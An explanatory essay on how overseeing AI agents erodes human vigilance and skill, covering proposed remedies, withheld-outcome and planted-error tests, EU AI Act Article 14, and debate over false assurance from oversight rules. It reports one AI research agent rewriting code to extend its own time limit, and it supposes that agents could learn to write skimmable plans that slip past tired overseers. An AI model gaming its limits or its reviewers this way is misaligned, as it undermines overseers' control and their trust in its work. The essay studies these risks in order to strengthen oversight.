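Stress tests and validation need people who can tell when something is missing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents gradually weakens this ability. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the irony of automation, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator still has to take over when something rare and difficult happens.

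Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of AI and other automation to skill loss, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance, but they give few figures. In one study they mention, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. This is early evidence, and it doesn't show whether those people would now write worse essays on their own. They also cite research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. These programmers tended to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew so distant from the code that even simple faults became hard to find and fix.

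People can rely on a tool without losing the skill to work without it. A programmer who skims an agent's code may still work well when the agent is unavailable. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots, who presumably still knew how to fly, failed to catch automation errors about 55% of the time, even when they could have checked the necessary information.

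To measure skill loss, an institution should compare overseers' unaided work before and after months of using the tool, ideally alongside that of colleagues who never had it. A utility about to introduce an AI advisor could do this fairly cheaply, but it has to run the first test before switching the advisor on.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems. The table gives a selection.

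| Remedy | What it involves | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at risky moments | Asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a major approval | Critical judgement |
| Fewer, fuller reviews | Automating checks that need no judgement, and grouping related actions into one review | Attention |
| Training | Teaching overseers which errors to expect and how to notice that their attention is slipping | Critical judgement |
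| Regular unaided work | Having overseers do the underlying task without AI | Skill |
| Breaks and rotation | Limiting long sessions, and moving people between assisted and unassisted work | Attention and skill |
| Separate roles | Keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision, and dropping targets that reward speed | Willingness to object |
| Monitoring | Checking whether reviews get quicker while approval rates stay the same | Early warning of decline |

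The researchers acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records to judge staff performance. People may also adapt to whatever the institution measures. If it tracks review time, an overseer can leave a plan open without reading it.

Regular unaided work is the most direct remedy for skill loss. The World Economic Forum article compares it to requiring pilots to fly without autopilot from time to time. Working unaided doesn't have to make decisions worse, because officials can make their own list first and then open the advisor's. This takes more of their time, but they get the practice and still have the tool's help.

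Newcomers are a harder problem because they may never learn to foresee outcomes on their own. Someone who has used an AI agent since their first day has no such skill to maintain, so they would need much more unaided work than an experienced official. This work would seem most wasteful to their employer when the advisor is clearly better than they are.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first reply is more convincing, because improving agents may also make fewer errors. Testing overseers without the agent would show whether they were adapting.

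Weak oversight could also reinforce itself through training. A tired overseer is likely to approve a fluent plan quickly. If developers count that approval as a success, they may train the agent to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. They suggest checking whether an agent's style shifts as its overseers tire.

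### Testing with withheld outcomes

An institution can measure independent foresight by withholding an outcome that it already knows about. For power cuts, the test could work like this:

1. Find an outcome that really happened elsewhere, such as phone masts failing during a planned cut in another region.
2. Remove it from the AI advisor's list for a practice case.
3. Give the case and the shortened list to one group of overseers, and the case alone to a similar group.
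4. Count how many people in each group raise the outcome.
5. Tell everyone what the list left out.

If 60% of the people without the list mention the masts but only 10% of those with it do, as in the power-cut example, the list has reduced the share of people who foresee that outcome by five-sixths. Without the comparison group, a 10% result could mean that few people would think of the masts even if they hadn't seen the list.

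About 15 people per group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 60% to 10%. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% with the same reliability would take nearly 400 per group, so most institutions would have to pool their results or use many cases.

Overseers could improve their score by naming every disaster they can think of. Testers should therefore include some cases where nothing important is missing, and count the baseless worries overseers raise.

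Airports have long tested security staff in a similar way. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the threat was fake. The fake images also give screeners practice, since they hardly ever see a real bomb.

Baggage screening is much easier to test than foresight. A screener checks so many bags that managers can soon calculate a meaningful score, while an official may approve only a dozen plans a year. The false weapon is also visible in the image the screener checks. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test that plants known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output. Overseers who miss them would get a break, a different task or more training. This would test whether people catch a visible mistake, but not whether they notice an omission.

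It isn't clear whether any organisation has withheld a known outcome from an AI advisor's list and counted how many overseers raised it. Some published experiments come close. The experiments with pruned fault trees left out known causes but didn't involve AI. Anthropic counted how many problems its testers caught that its automated check had missed, but the testers were judging commands and didn't have a list of consequences. A full test would fit well into the agency evaluations RAND has proposed.

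In a live test, the AI advisor would leave a known outcome out of its advice on a real plan to see whether overseers foresee it themselves. This would be more realistic than a practice case, but an overseer might approve a dangerous plan, so the system would have to restore the missing outcome before the approval took effect. Even with that safeguard, the test would probably overestimate the overseers' foresight, because an institution can withhold only outcomes that somebody has already thought of, and outcomes nobody has thought of may be harder to foresee.

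### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of it. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. The Article doesn't require anyone to measure how well overseers resist automation bias in practice.

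As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' legal summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same date for the part of the Act that includes Article 14. The new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, is 2 August 2028.

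An AI advisor that helps a utility decide where to cut power could count as critical infrastructure. Whether Article 14 would then cover outcomes the advisor omits is open to interpretation. Most of the Article's requirements concern output the advisor has produced, which an overseer can interpret, disregard or reverse. But overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, so a provider that knows its advisor doesn't model communications should presumably tell them. The Article probably couldn't cover a gap that nobody knows about. A regulator could accept a withheld-outcome test as evidence of effective oversight, but the Article doesn't require one.

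The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. The World Economic Forum article explains that a token human review doesn't satisfy this rule, because the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. That data could include facts the tool left out, which makes the rule broader than Article 14 in one respect. But the rule protects people from decisions about them personally, such as a refused loan, so it probably wouldn't cover a power cut to a whole district.

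### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a human in the loop often gives only the appearance of supervision. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In their view, people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The overseer may then take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

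One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent built by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who reviewed only the finished results could easily have missed this.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and organising it in layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI-written report, developers might look for declining performance across many reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The wider layers could also help with omissions. Someone who compares a year of incidents with a year of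 forecasts might notice that the forecasts leave out phone masts, even if a single official never does.

Passi and Singh also want to keep human oversight. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for it by giving overseers enough time, training and authority, and by opening the records to independent review after a failure. Both sides therefore agree that requiring a person to approve each action isn't enough. In the approval-screen experiment, the best screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half, which supports the more hopeful view that design matters.

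False assurance does the most damage when it leads an institution to relax its other safeguards. Suppose an automated check lets through 20 dangerous actions a year, and human reviewers stop one in 20 of these, about the rate in Anthropic's tests. That leaves 19. Now suppose managers, reassured that a person approves everything, give the agent wider permissions, and the check lets through 22. The reviewers still stop about one, leaving 21, which is more than the 20 the institution would have had with the old permissions and no reviewers.

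The World Economic Forum article proposes that oversight rules require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just be present. Regulators could apply this by asking institutions to report how many planted errors and withheld outcomes their overseers catch. The managers in this example would then know that their reviewers stop only one dangerous action in 20, and could set the agent's permissions accordingly.
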